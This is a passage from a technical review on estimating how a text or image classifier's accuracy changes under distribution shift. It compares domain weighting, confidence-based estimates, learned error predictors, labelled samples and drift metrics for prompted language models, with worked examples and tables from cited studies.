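In the earlier example, the error rate is 5% on plain reviews and 25% on sarcastic ones, and sarcasm makes up 20% of book reviews and 50% of camera reviews. A perfectly calibrated domain classifier that can recognise sarcasm gives a sarcastic review a 71% chance of being a camera review, and a plain one a 38% chance. Weighting each book review by this probability raises the sarcastic share from 20% to 32% and the estimated error from 9% to 11.3%. The true camera error is 15%, so this method predicts 2.3 points of the 6-point increase without any camera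 labels.

This weighting finds only part of the loss because the weighted source texts resemble a mixture of the kinds of text common to both domains rather than the target. Weighting each source text by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability (71% to 29%, for example) would make the weighted texts resemble the target and find all 6 points. But texts much more typical of the target would get very large weights, and a few of them could determine the result.

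Unlike JS, these estimates use the model's own mistakes, so they can distinguish a target full of sarcasm from one full of easy praise. They can't account for a kind of text that never occurs in the source. The paper's tests, on census records and satellite images, include losses from harder cases and losses from unfamiliar ones. One model predicted whether people had jobs. Its training data over-represented people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most of them are still in school. The model was 69% accurate on the general population, and retraining with suitable weights raised this to 80%. Another model had seen only people aged 25 or under, and most of its accuracy loss came from unfamiliar cases, so it needed new data on older people.

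The paper does not test this approach on text, where it may be harder to use. Domain classifiers can often tell review categories apart by product words alone. Almost every book review would then get a weight close to zero, and the small differences between weights might reflect subject matter more than difficulty.

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates how difficult a question is for a language model from the model's hidden representations before it generates an answer, but leaves broader generalisation to unseen domains for future work. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small test of such generalisation. It fits a linear model to embeddings of problems from DeepMath, which have difficulty labels, and applies it to GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems. As expected, the GSM8K problems get lower difficulty scores. GSM8K has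 no difficulty labels, so the test confirms the direction of the difference but not its size, which is needed to predict a drop in accuracy.

Language models can estimate difficulty from text with moderate accuracy. *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) compares such estimates with difficulty calculated from responses to 787 reading questions. The Spearman correlation was 0.48, and less suitable prompts gave values as low as 0.21. Averaging over a whole domain would cancel some of the errors in individual estimates, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias. For example, if the model consistently rated text with technical vocabulary as too difficult, camera reviews would still look harder than they are.

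Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that human difficulty labels mainly reflect what people find hard, which may differ from what language models find hard. It describes item response theory as a common foundation for measuring both question difficulty and model ability. Both are estimated from a record of which models answered which questions correctly, and making that record normally requires the correct answers.

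All these methods, like label-free estimates of accuracy, need an assumption about how the labels in the two domains are related. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabelled text can't replace that assumption. A million camera reviews would show the shop exactly how often customers write "light for its size", but not how often they mean it as a complaint.

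## Do distances predict better than model confidence, error predictors or a few labels?

Distances mostly don't predict accuracy better than the alternatives, though the evidence against them comes largely from images. On images, a classifier's own confidence has predicted its accuracy better than distances have, at least when the new data differ from the old in an unfamiliar way. On text, Elsahar and Gallé found little difference between the two. A few hundred labels from the new domain often predict accuracy as well as any of these methods, and the resulting estimate has a known margin of error.

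### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chose. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over the target texts. This average would equal the accuracy if 80% of the answers with 80% confidence were right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimate is usually too high.

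Other methods correct for this with labelled source text. Suppose the shop's classifier gets eight of ten held-out book reviews right, and its confidences are as follows:

| Reviews | Confidence in each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80, 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Cameras | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.75, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.86 |

Average confidence puts the accuracy on camera reviews at 86%, which is higher than the known accuracy on books.

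Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy, which here gives 80 − (91 − 86) = 75%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed DoC for image classifiers, but Elsahar and Gallé had called the same fall in confidence CONF two years earlier. The fall can also replace a distance in a regression, if there are labelled data from other domains to fit the regression.

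Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source texts above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those texts. The classifier's accuracy on the ten book reviews is 80%, so any threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 works, because eight of the reviews are above it. Seven of the ten camera reviews are above the same threshold, so the estimated accuracy on them is 70%. The reviews below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong, as long as their number equals the number of errors.

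Temperature scaling adjusts confidences by dividing the classifier's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two labels and T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The user picks the T that makes average confidence equal accuracy on source text, then averages the adjusted confidences on target text.

All of these estimates need labels only from the source domain, so a team with only labelled book reviews can use them immediately, whereas using a distance requires fitting a regression first. But the corrections assume that confidence has the same relation to correctness in both domains. If the classifier wrongly scores "grainy" as praise, with as much confidence as it has for "excellent", none of the estimates will reflect the mistake.

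### Confidence against distance on images

Guillory and colleagues compared the two approaches on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every measure except average confidence and the direct version of DoC, which needed no fitting, they fitted a line relating the size of the shift to the loss of accuracy on artificially altered photographs, such as blurred ones. They then forecast the accuracy of 12 kinds of network on six "natural" shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches.

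| Forecast | Average error on natural shifts (points) |
|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 23 |
| PAD | no significant improvement on 23 |
| MMD (kernel distance) | 10 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| DoC, subtracted directly | 7.2 |
| DoC, with a fitted line | 5.0 |

No distance had a lower error than average confidence, and that includes Fréchet distance between the networks' own embeddings.

Fréchet distance and DoC did equally well, however, when the test images had also been altered artificially, but in different ways from the images used for fitting. Both had errors of 3.9 points, compared with 33 for assuming no change. So Fréchet distance did contain information about the accuracy loss, but the line fitted on blurred photographs to convert it into points evidently didn't work for sketches.

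This may explain why distances did better in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment on text. Elsahar and Gallé fitted each line to other review categories or treebanks, so the new shift was of the same kind as the old ones. There, PAD* did slightly better than confidence on sentiment, at least without the added tags. A shop with labels in several product categories is closer to their setup than to that of Guillory and colleagues.

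Confidence-based estimates can also fail. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy was 87 points lower than on ordinary photographs. DoC's estimate of that drop was off by 39 points, or 29 after Guillory and colleagues refitted the line on natural shifts. DoC also made the estimates worse for two kinds of blur and for one network trained on heavily altered images.

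Distance had looked more promising a year earlier. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, created thousands of labelled datasets by changing the backgrounds of images and then rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering them. Across these datasets, Fréchet distance had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy. They predicted accuracy from this distance with a straight line, and also with a small neural network that was given summaries of the embeddings' means and covariances as well. The table compares their forecasts for five real datasets with an estimate that counts every answer above a fixed confidence as correct.

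| Test set | True accuracy | Line on Fréchet distance | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 | Confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

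Despite the high correlation, the line was off by 14 points on both USPS and Caltech. Caltech's photographs show one prominent object on a plain background, which makes them easy to classify but unlike the cluttered training images. The line predicted a loss because a distance only measures how far the images are from the training data. The neural network also had information about the direction of the difference, and Deng and Zheng suggest that it had learned to associate plain backgrounds with high accuracy.

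The comparison with confidence is less informative because the confidence estimates depend heavily on the threshold and there are only five test sets. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the typical error on photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and even at 0.7 the typical error on digits was 18 points. ATC removes much of this dependence by fitting the threshold on source data.

This method would be difficult to apply to text because a random edit can change the correct label. Removing the word "not" from a review can reverse its label, whereas a photograph of a dog keeps its label when the background is replaced.

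### Using distance to check confidence

Distance can also correct confidence-based accuracy estimates. Roschewitz and Glocker added their distance check to ATC, so that distant inputs count as errors. If 850 of 1,000 camera reviews exceed the ATC threshold, but 40 of those are too far from the book reviews, the estimate falls from 85% to 81%.

The table gives average errors in points for some of their image tasks. The last column uses a separate distance threshold for each class.

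| Task | DoC | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to newly collected photographs | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 19.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 55.4 | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Camera traps in new locations | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The median reduction in error compared with ATC was 30%. The largest reductions came where model confidence had failed almost completely as a predictor. A network trained on handwritten digits evidently misclassifies some house numbers with high confidence, and the distance check detects many of these errors.

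Adding the distance check also reduced the agreement method's error by a median of 13%. That method trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses the share of inputs on which they agree as the accuracy estimate.

The distance check made estimates worse for the camera traps, where some animal species were missing from the validation data used to set the thresholds. Because the check can only lower an estimate, it can be far too pessimistic when nearly everything looks unfamiliar, as with the paintings and cartoons. On those images, another confidence method, based on the Wasserstein distance between the known source labels and the model's predicted probabilities, was off by only 12.6 points. Roschewitz and Glocker assumed that no labelled shifted data would be available, so they didn't test a regression on distance alone. Their results are evidence that, for images,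 distance adds useful information to confidence.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improved confidence estimates another way, by correcting each predicted class separately. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction for all classes can't fix both errors. In one test, they ran a skin-lesion classifier on images from seven other collections. Average confidence was off by 20.8 points, DoC by 15.3, temperature scaling by 11.0 and ATC by 8.3. Class-wise ATC reduced the error to 6.0 points, and averaging several corrected estimates reduced it to 3.9. They chose a different combination of estimates for each task, so the 3.9 figure may be optimistic if test results influenced the choice.

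These results are also from images, and the main comparisons are among confidence methods. Li and colleagues plan to add Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check, so the study doesn't show whether distance would have improved the estimates.

Class-wise correction can still give inaccurate estimates under label shift. The earlier classifier that gets 95% of favourable reviews and 85% of complaints right does well on this test. When complaints make up a fifth of reviews, 96% of its "favourable" answers and 81% of its "complaint" answers are right. Applying those rates to its answers when complaints make up three-fifths gives an estimated accuracy of 88%, close to the true 89%. But for the classifier that gets 85% of favourable reviews and 95% of complaints right, the same calculation gives 75%, while accuracy rises from 87% to 91%. Both calculations assume that confidence within each kind of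 answer stays the same. Li and colleagues found the class-wise versions more robust to changes in class proportions than the ordinary ones, but still off by 21.7 points in a test that contained only the two rarest classes.

They don't claim a guarantee under arbitrary shift. For severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample from the new domain to check the estimate. They treat strong disagreement between different confidence scores as a sign that the shift may be severe.

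### Training a second model to predict the errors

A learned error predictor looks at the text itself as well as the classifier's answer. Rammouz and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Train or prompt a base classifier for the task.
2. Run it on labelled text it hasn't seen, and record which answers are wrong.
3. Train a second model to predict those errors, or show a language model examples of right and wrong answers and ask it to judge new ones.
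4. Apply the second model to unlabelled text from a new domain. If it flags 120 of 1,000 answers as wrong, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

The second model also makes mistakes, but the wrong answers it misses and the right answers it flags partly cancel out. Suppose it flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. On a domain where the classifier is 90% accurate, the second model flags 70 wrong and 45 right answers out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy is 88.5%. On a domain where the classifier is 80% accurate, the estimate is 82%. The estimates rank the two domains correctly, but they differ by 6.5 points instead of 10.

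The ranking depends on these rates staying the same across domains. If unfamiliar camera terms raise the share of correct answers that are flagged from 5% to 8%, the accuracy estimate for a 90% accurate classifier drops by another 2.7 points. That hardly matters when accuracy differs by ten points between domains, but it can reverse the order of two domains that differ by one or two.

Rammouz and colleagues tested the method on two text collections. The first contains over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, and the task is to recognise offensive language. The second contains Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, with 1,000 each of positive, neutral and negative reviews per category. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between estimated and true accuracy across domains.

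| Method | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| "Semantic drift" baseline | 0.042 | 0.302 |
| Average confidence of GPT-4o-mini in its own labels | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Linear error predictor | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| RoBERTa error predictor | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini error predictor | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B error predictor | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| Gemma-3-12B error predictor | 0.635 | −0.015 |
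| Qwen-3-32B error predictor | 0.314 | −0.139 |

The best language models ranked cities fairly well. On product categories, only LLaMa and the linear model, which counts words and word pairs, did better than the drift baseline, and not by much. With only 15 domains to rank, a correlation of 0.39 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.30.

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on products partly to the smaller spread in true accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 2.8 for cities. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If an estimate equals the true accuracy plus an unrelated error, its correlation with true accuracy is

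s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and e that of the errors. LLaMa's correlation of 0.625 on cities then implies errors of about 3.5 points. With the same errors and a spread of 1.5 points, the correlation would fall to 0.39, which is almost exactly what LLaMa achieved on products.

Gemma's correlation should also have fallen to about 0.4, but it fell to zero. The narrower spread can't explain that drop, or why the linear model did better on products than on cities. Gemma's predicted errors must have matched the classifiers' real mistakes less well on product reviews. This fits the second factor that Rammouz and colleagues identify, the agreement between predicted and actual error patterns. A user can't check that agreement in a new domain without labels, so the good result on cities doesn't help much in choosing an error predictor for another task.

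The table also doesn't show that distances between inputs do badly. The "semantic drift" baseline compares the texts of labels and ignores the words of the reviews. As described, it would give every valid label a score of 1, so valid labels alone could not produce a ranking. The correlations in the table must therefore come from predictions outside the list of labels or from a calculation that differs from the description. The discussion also names a third baseline, "covariate shift", but the tables contain only the other two. The study is evidence that error predictors can rank domains, but only weak evidence against JS divergence, PAD or embedding distances.

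With two labels, an error predictor also works much like the agreement method above, because judging that "offensive" is wrong amounts to choosing "not offensive". The estimated accuracy is then the share of texts on which the two classifiers agree. This estimate is misleading when both make the same mistakes, which could easily happen with sarcasm.

### Forecasting from a system's own history

A company that has run a system for years has labelled records of how its accuracy changed, and can fit a regression to them. Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2021) did this for a German voice assistant in *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models*. The assistant's model works out what a user wants and which words matter, such as the song and artist in a music request. The researchers trained a new model every three weeks for 52 cycles in each of four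 areas, and measured how its error rate changed in the following cycle.

Their regression combined distances and confidence. One feature was how much farther the new requests were from the training data than the old test requests, using embeddings from both a pretrained encoder and the trained model. The other features were the accuracy of a classifier that told old requests from new ones and the model's average confidence in its answers. Using all the features worked best, and removing those based on the trained model's embeddings reduced performance most.

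| Area | Range of actual changes in error rate (points) | Average forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Music | −2.9 to 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Smart home | −4.0 to 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Shopping | −6.1 to 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Video | −7.5 to 10.0 | 3.0 |

Do and colleagues don't compare these errors with a forecast of no change, so it isn't clear how much the regression contributed. They ran a better test on a longer series of 61 music cycles, where they used the regression to decide whether to keep the old model for another cycle or retrain. They counted keeping it as right if a new model would have been at most one point better. They kept the old model in 45 of 60 cases, and 82% of those decisions were right.

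Keeping the old model would have been right in 77% of all cases, so about 34 or 35 of 45 randomly picked cycles would have been safe. With the regression, 37 were safe, so it avoided only two or three bad decisions. In the four-area test, it beat random choice in ten of 12 comparisons, and both failures were for smart-home requests with strict limits on the acceptable loss.

The test was also somewhat easier than real use. Do and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so a forecast for one cycle could draw on labelled results from later cycles, which a company making the decision at the time would not have. The company would also need to have labelled test data in every past cycle to fit the regression.

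### Labelling a sample

If the shop can label some camera reviews, it can estimate accuracy directly. It draws n reviews at random, labels them and counts how many the classifier got right. If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of this estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The number of unlabelled reviews doesn't matter much, as long as it is far larger than the sample.

| Labels | Standard error at 85% accuracy | Standard error at 95% accuracy |
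|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 160 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

At 85% accuracy, an estimate from 160 labels has a standard error of 2.8 points, roughly the prediction error of the best text metrics on MultiNLI. Labeling 160 reviews would take less than an hour at 20 seconds each. Labeling would cost far more for tasks that need a doctor or a lawyer.

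A labeled sample has other advantages over a forecast of the same accuracy. It works under covariate, label and concept shift, provided the labels follow the current labeling rules. It also provides a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A drift metric's average error is measured on domains where researchers had labels, and the next domain may not resemble them.

Labels compare less well when accuracy hardly changes. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on Amazon categories, the best metrics had an error of 0.8 points. Matching that error takes about 1,000 labels for a classifier that is 93% accurate. With 160 labels, the standard error is 2.0 points, which is worse than the 1.5-point error from assuming no change. But 160 labels would almost certainly reveal a large loss, such as a fall from 93% to 75%.

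Regression on distances also needs labels. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled domains were enough for acceptable forecasts, and with 1,000 test reviews in each, that meant 3,000 labels. When all the other domains were available for fitting, PAD*'s forecasts were off by 2.15 points on average. At 85% accuracy, labelling about 175 reviews from the new domain gives an estimate with the same average error. The shop would need to forecast accuracy in at least 17 new domains before the regression saved any labels, although after that each further domain would need no new labels.

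Error predictors give similar results. LLaMa's implied error of 3.5 points when ranking cities is about what 125 labelled tweets per city would give. Ranking all 15 cities that well by hand would take nearly 1,900 labels, so a good error predictor could save work if the ranking is repeated often. Domains with nearly equal accuracy are hard to separate by any method. At 70% accuracy, the shop would need about 7,500 labels in each of two categories for a 1.5-point difference between them to be twice its standard error.

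The shop can also combine labels with confidence. Suppose the classifier gets 85% of the 160 labelled camera reviews right, and its average confidence is 88% on those reviews but 86% on all camera reviews. The labelled sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the shop can lower its accuracy estimate by two points, to 83%. Overconfidence doesn't bias the result, because it affects both averages equally. The gain in precision is modest. If confidence has a correlation of 0.4 with being right, the correction reduces the standard error from 2.8 to about 2.6 points, which is about as much as labelling 30 more reviews would.

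## Do drift metrics say anything about prompted large language models?

There is little evidence that drift metrics predict the accuracy of prompted large language models, and it isn't obvious what such a metric should measure. A distance needs a reference text. For the shop's classifier, that was the book reviews the shop trained it on. If the shop instead prompts a general language model to classify each camera review as favourable or not, there is no single training domain to measure from, because the model learned from web pages, books, code and probably thousands of camera reviews.

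### What to measure the distance from

Each possible reference text answers a different question.

| Reference text | What a distance from it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus | Text of a kind the model rarely met | How hard the task is |
| Fine-tuning data | Requests unlike those the model learned to answer | What the model already knew from pre-training |
| Examples in the prompt | Inputs that the examples don't illustrate | Nearly everything the model learned earlier |
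| Last month's traffic | A change in what users send | Whether the model did well last month |

Most companies keep their pre-training and fine-tuning data secret, so the shop could use only the last two. Five example reviews contain so few words that a word-frequency distance from them would be mostly noise. Calderon and colleagues' few-shot correlations come from too few domains to show whether distance helps. *LPDS* (2026) describes a more selective reference, the variations of a problem that the model has already answered correctly, but identifying those requires knowing the correct answers.

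Last month's traffic is the easiest reference to obtain. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors queries for drift in an application with hundreds of millions of users. The paper reports that some of the monitored features carry information about user satisfaction, but leaves their relation to runtime quality metrics for future work.

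Comparing inputs also can't detect a change in the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began. If the developers' requests had stayed the same, the distance between new and earlier requests would have stayed near zero.

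### Distance from the pre-training corpus

Some developers publish their pre-training data, so researchers can test the first reference. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared benchmark tasks with two such corpora, the Pile and C4.

The first experiment kept the task fixed and changed the language. Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the mostly English Pile, had to tell which of two internet forums a post came from. It did best on the English posts, which had the lowest KL divergence from the Pile, and worse on translations, which had much higher divergences. Accuracy tended to fall gradually as more of each post was translated.

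The relationship largely disappeared across different tasks. Yauney and colleagues correlated six similarity measures with three models' scores on BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tasks. They tested two of the models both with and without examples in the prompt, giving 30 correlations. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

That is weaker evidence against similarity than it sounds. The reported p-values imply about 16 tasks, so few that a correlation would have to exceed about 0.72 in magnitude to pass the corrected threshold. KL divergence had correlations of −0.67 and −0.64 with Flan-T5 XL, the best of the three models, and both were in the expected direction. But most of the other correlations were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign.

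One of their examples shows why distance can fail here even with unlimited data. They again gave the model forum posts and asked whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as in the first task, but accuracy was no better than chance. A distance between texts doesn't depend on the question in the prompt, so it is the same for an easy question about a camera review and an impossible one.

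### Natural context drift

A more recent study kept the question fixed and changed the passage that contains the answer. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used the editing history of Wikipedia. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Take passages from question-answering datasets based on Wikipedia, and find versions that people have since edited.
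2. For questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, check that the edited version still contains it.
3. Find the article with the same title in the model's training data, and record the highest embedding similarity between its content and the edited passage.
4. Discard every question that the model answers correctly without the passage.
5. Sort the remaining cases into ten similarity bins, and compute the model's accuracy in each.

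Three of the six datasets (two versions of SQuAD and an adversarial dataset) require finding a phrase in a passage. The other three involve yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), causes and effects (WikiWhy) and combining several passages (HotpotQA). The eight models have about 1 to 13 billion parameters, and their training data is public.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell, with an average correlation of 0.684 and a spread of 0.291 across tasks and models. On average, accuracy was 6.6 points lower for each 0.1 drop in similarity. The fall was steeper for SQuAD 2.0 (8.4 points) and shallower for HotpotQA (2.4 points). It also appeared with three other embedding models and with prompts for step-by-step reasoning.

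Heavy editing might have ruined some passages, so Wu and colleagues had doctoral students answer questions from each similarity bin on four of the datasets. The students' accuracy showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the passages remained usable.

The correlation overstates how well similarity predicts whether a single answer is correct, because it is calculated from bin averages. Suppose accuracy falls in equal steps from 70% in the top bin to 30% in the bottom one, with the same number of questions in each. The correlation is 1 across bins but about 0.26 across single questions.

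The size of the fall also calls for caution. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right 71.1% of the time in the top bin and 12.5% in the bin for similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%. Step 4 probably explains why the model did worse than that, because it leaves only questions that the model gets wrong by itself. If an edited passage no longer helps and the model repeats its original answer, that answer is always wrong.

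This model answered 49% of the BoolQ cases correctly without the passage. If that share was the same in every bin, and the model would still have got those cases right with the passage, adding them back would make accuracy fall from about 85% to 55% instead of from 71% to 12.5%. That drop is still large, but about half the original size. The lowest bin may also contain very few questions. For example, 12.5% could be one right answer out of eight, which would have a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 47%.

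### Could memorised passages explain the result?

Exact copies of the edited passages in the training data probably can't explain the result. Wu and colleagues searched for such copies and found them for 0.2% to 8.7% of the passages, depending on the dataset and model. Step 4 also removes cases where the model already knows the answer.

Exact copies would mostly fall in the top similarity bin, so their share there could still be well above 8.7% and raise accuracy in that bin. An exact search also misses near-copies. A model might fail a question without a passage but recall the original article when the prompt contains a passage that differs from it by a few words. This help would disappear as the number of edits grows.

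In that case, similarity would measure how much the model can rely on memorized text, and it could still be useful for forecasting. But the forecast might not hold for the shop's new camera reviews, because the training data contains no earlier version of them.

### Distance from fine-tuning data

The closest 2026 test is Seegmiller and Preum's *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. They tested each model on prompts from later months, other user groups or other places. In every test, they used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of an "oracle" model fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts.

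They measured shift mainly with MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are distributed over clusters of embeddings. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean a larger difference. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. The results in the table are averages over the three models.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
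| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Text differed least between user groups, as measured by MAUVE, but the models lost accuracy about twice as often across user groups as on later months. Text differed far more between places than between user groups, yet the models lost accuracy at almost the same rate in both cases.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAUVE. For later months, the oracle's training data covered a period that included the other model's training months, so the two models learned from similar prompts, whereas for user groups and places their training prompts came from separate sources. In the tests on later months, both the shift and the loss rate grew with the time gap, as they should if the drift metric is useful.

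The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the answers became. If the oracle's answers were always slightly better, the other model would lose every comparison even though users might hardly notice the difference. As with the target drop, we can't subtract the loss rate from a known accuracy to get a forecast.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for models fine-tuned to recognise security flaws in computer code. Accuracy fell by more than 35 points as the distance between a piece of code and its nearest neighbours in the training set grew. But the sharpest losses were on code from unfamiliar projects, even though code from later years was farthest from the training set.

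Some errors also became more common as code became more similar to the training data. The false-alarm rate for code with a repaired flaw rose from 9.4% when the code was least similar to the vulnerable training examples to 58.8% when it was most similar. A repair may change only a few characters, so the repaired version can look almost identical to the flawed one.

Both studies fine-tuned their models, and there appears to be no published test of whether input distances predict the accuracy of the leading 2026 models when they are only prompted. Results for RoBERTa or DistilBERT can't substitute for such a test, because those classifiers learned the task from the source domain and so had a clear reason to do worse on text unlike it. A prompted model may already have learned to judge camera reviews before the shop wrote its prompt.

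### Predicting the quality of summaries

The reference text can be any text on which someone has already measured the model's performance, even if the model wasn't trained on it. *DA-Pred* (Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri, 2025) applied this approach to summarisation with Llama 3.1 8B, both as released and after fine-tuning.

They used 14 datasets from medicine, science, law, government, news and conversation, and built 392 comparisons between a source and a target. The outcome was the change in a weighted average of several quality scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. These included ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, and ratings by GPT-4o-mini. Afzal and colleagues then fitted regressions with three kinds of feature:

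- distances and overlaps between source and target texts, namely vocabulary overlap, overlap between the words with the highest TF-IDF weights, KL divergence and the cosine similarity of embeddings;
- the variety of the words and the complexity of the sentences;
- the quality of the model's summaries on the source.

With all features, the regression they recommend had an average error of 0.03, an RMSE of 0.19 and an R² of 0.92, meaning it accounted for 92% of the variation in the outcome. A baseline with only word-based features and ROUGE had an average error of 0.04, an RMSE of 0.23 and an R² of 0.41.

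The gap in R² is misleading. If both versions predicted the same outcome, lowering the RMSE from 0.23 to 0.19 would raise R² only from 0.41 to about 0.60. The baseline seems to predict the change in ROUGE alone, so the two R² values aren't comparable. Cross-validation also split the data by comparison rather than by dataset, so the regression could learn from other comparisons involving the same target.

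A test on four new datasets avoids that problem. The predicted changes differed from the average human ratings by only 0.04 to 0.08. This is encouraging, but the test covers just four datasets and 25 samples, and the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.4.

Distances contributed little once the regression included more informative features. In the baseline, automatic feature selection often chose vocabulary overlap and sometimes TF-IDF overlap. In the full version, the features it chose most often all measured aspects of summary quality on the source, such as coherence and factual accuracy.

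Part of that result arises because the outcome is calculated from the source quality, which builds in some correlation between them, as with source drop and in-domain difference. The selection therefore shows that distances added little to this regression, but it doesn't show that they carry no information about target quality.

### Changes in the model and over a conversation

Researchers also use "drift" for changes inside a model. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings from 26 models and tracked how their geometry changed. Three measures of that change had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with the loss of accuracy on a sentiment task. Raju also altered 15 language models with noise, lower numerical precision or small changes to their weights, and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.92.

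These correlations are much higher than most between text distance and accuracy loss, but the texts stayed the same throughout. More noise changes the embeddings more and also lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that rises with noise would correlate well with accuracy loss. The shop could use such a measure to check a new version of an open model on its old book reviews, but not to predict how the model will handle camera reviews.

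Accuracy can also decline within a single conversation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks such as keeping track of stock in several warehouses. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the logical coherence of its answers fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. None of the signals gave a reliable early warning of the decline across models.

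Those signals come from the model's answers, and Şenol didn't test distances between inputs. In some of the conversations, the questions stayed equally easy and the same program generated every message, so the distance between early and late messages would probably have stayed small. Yet accuracy after turn 20 was only 10% to 14%. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy on the same kind of task was 82% to 86%.
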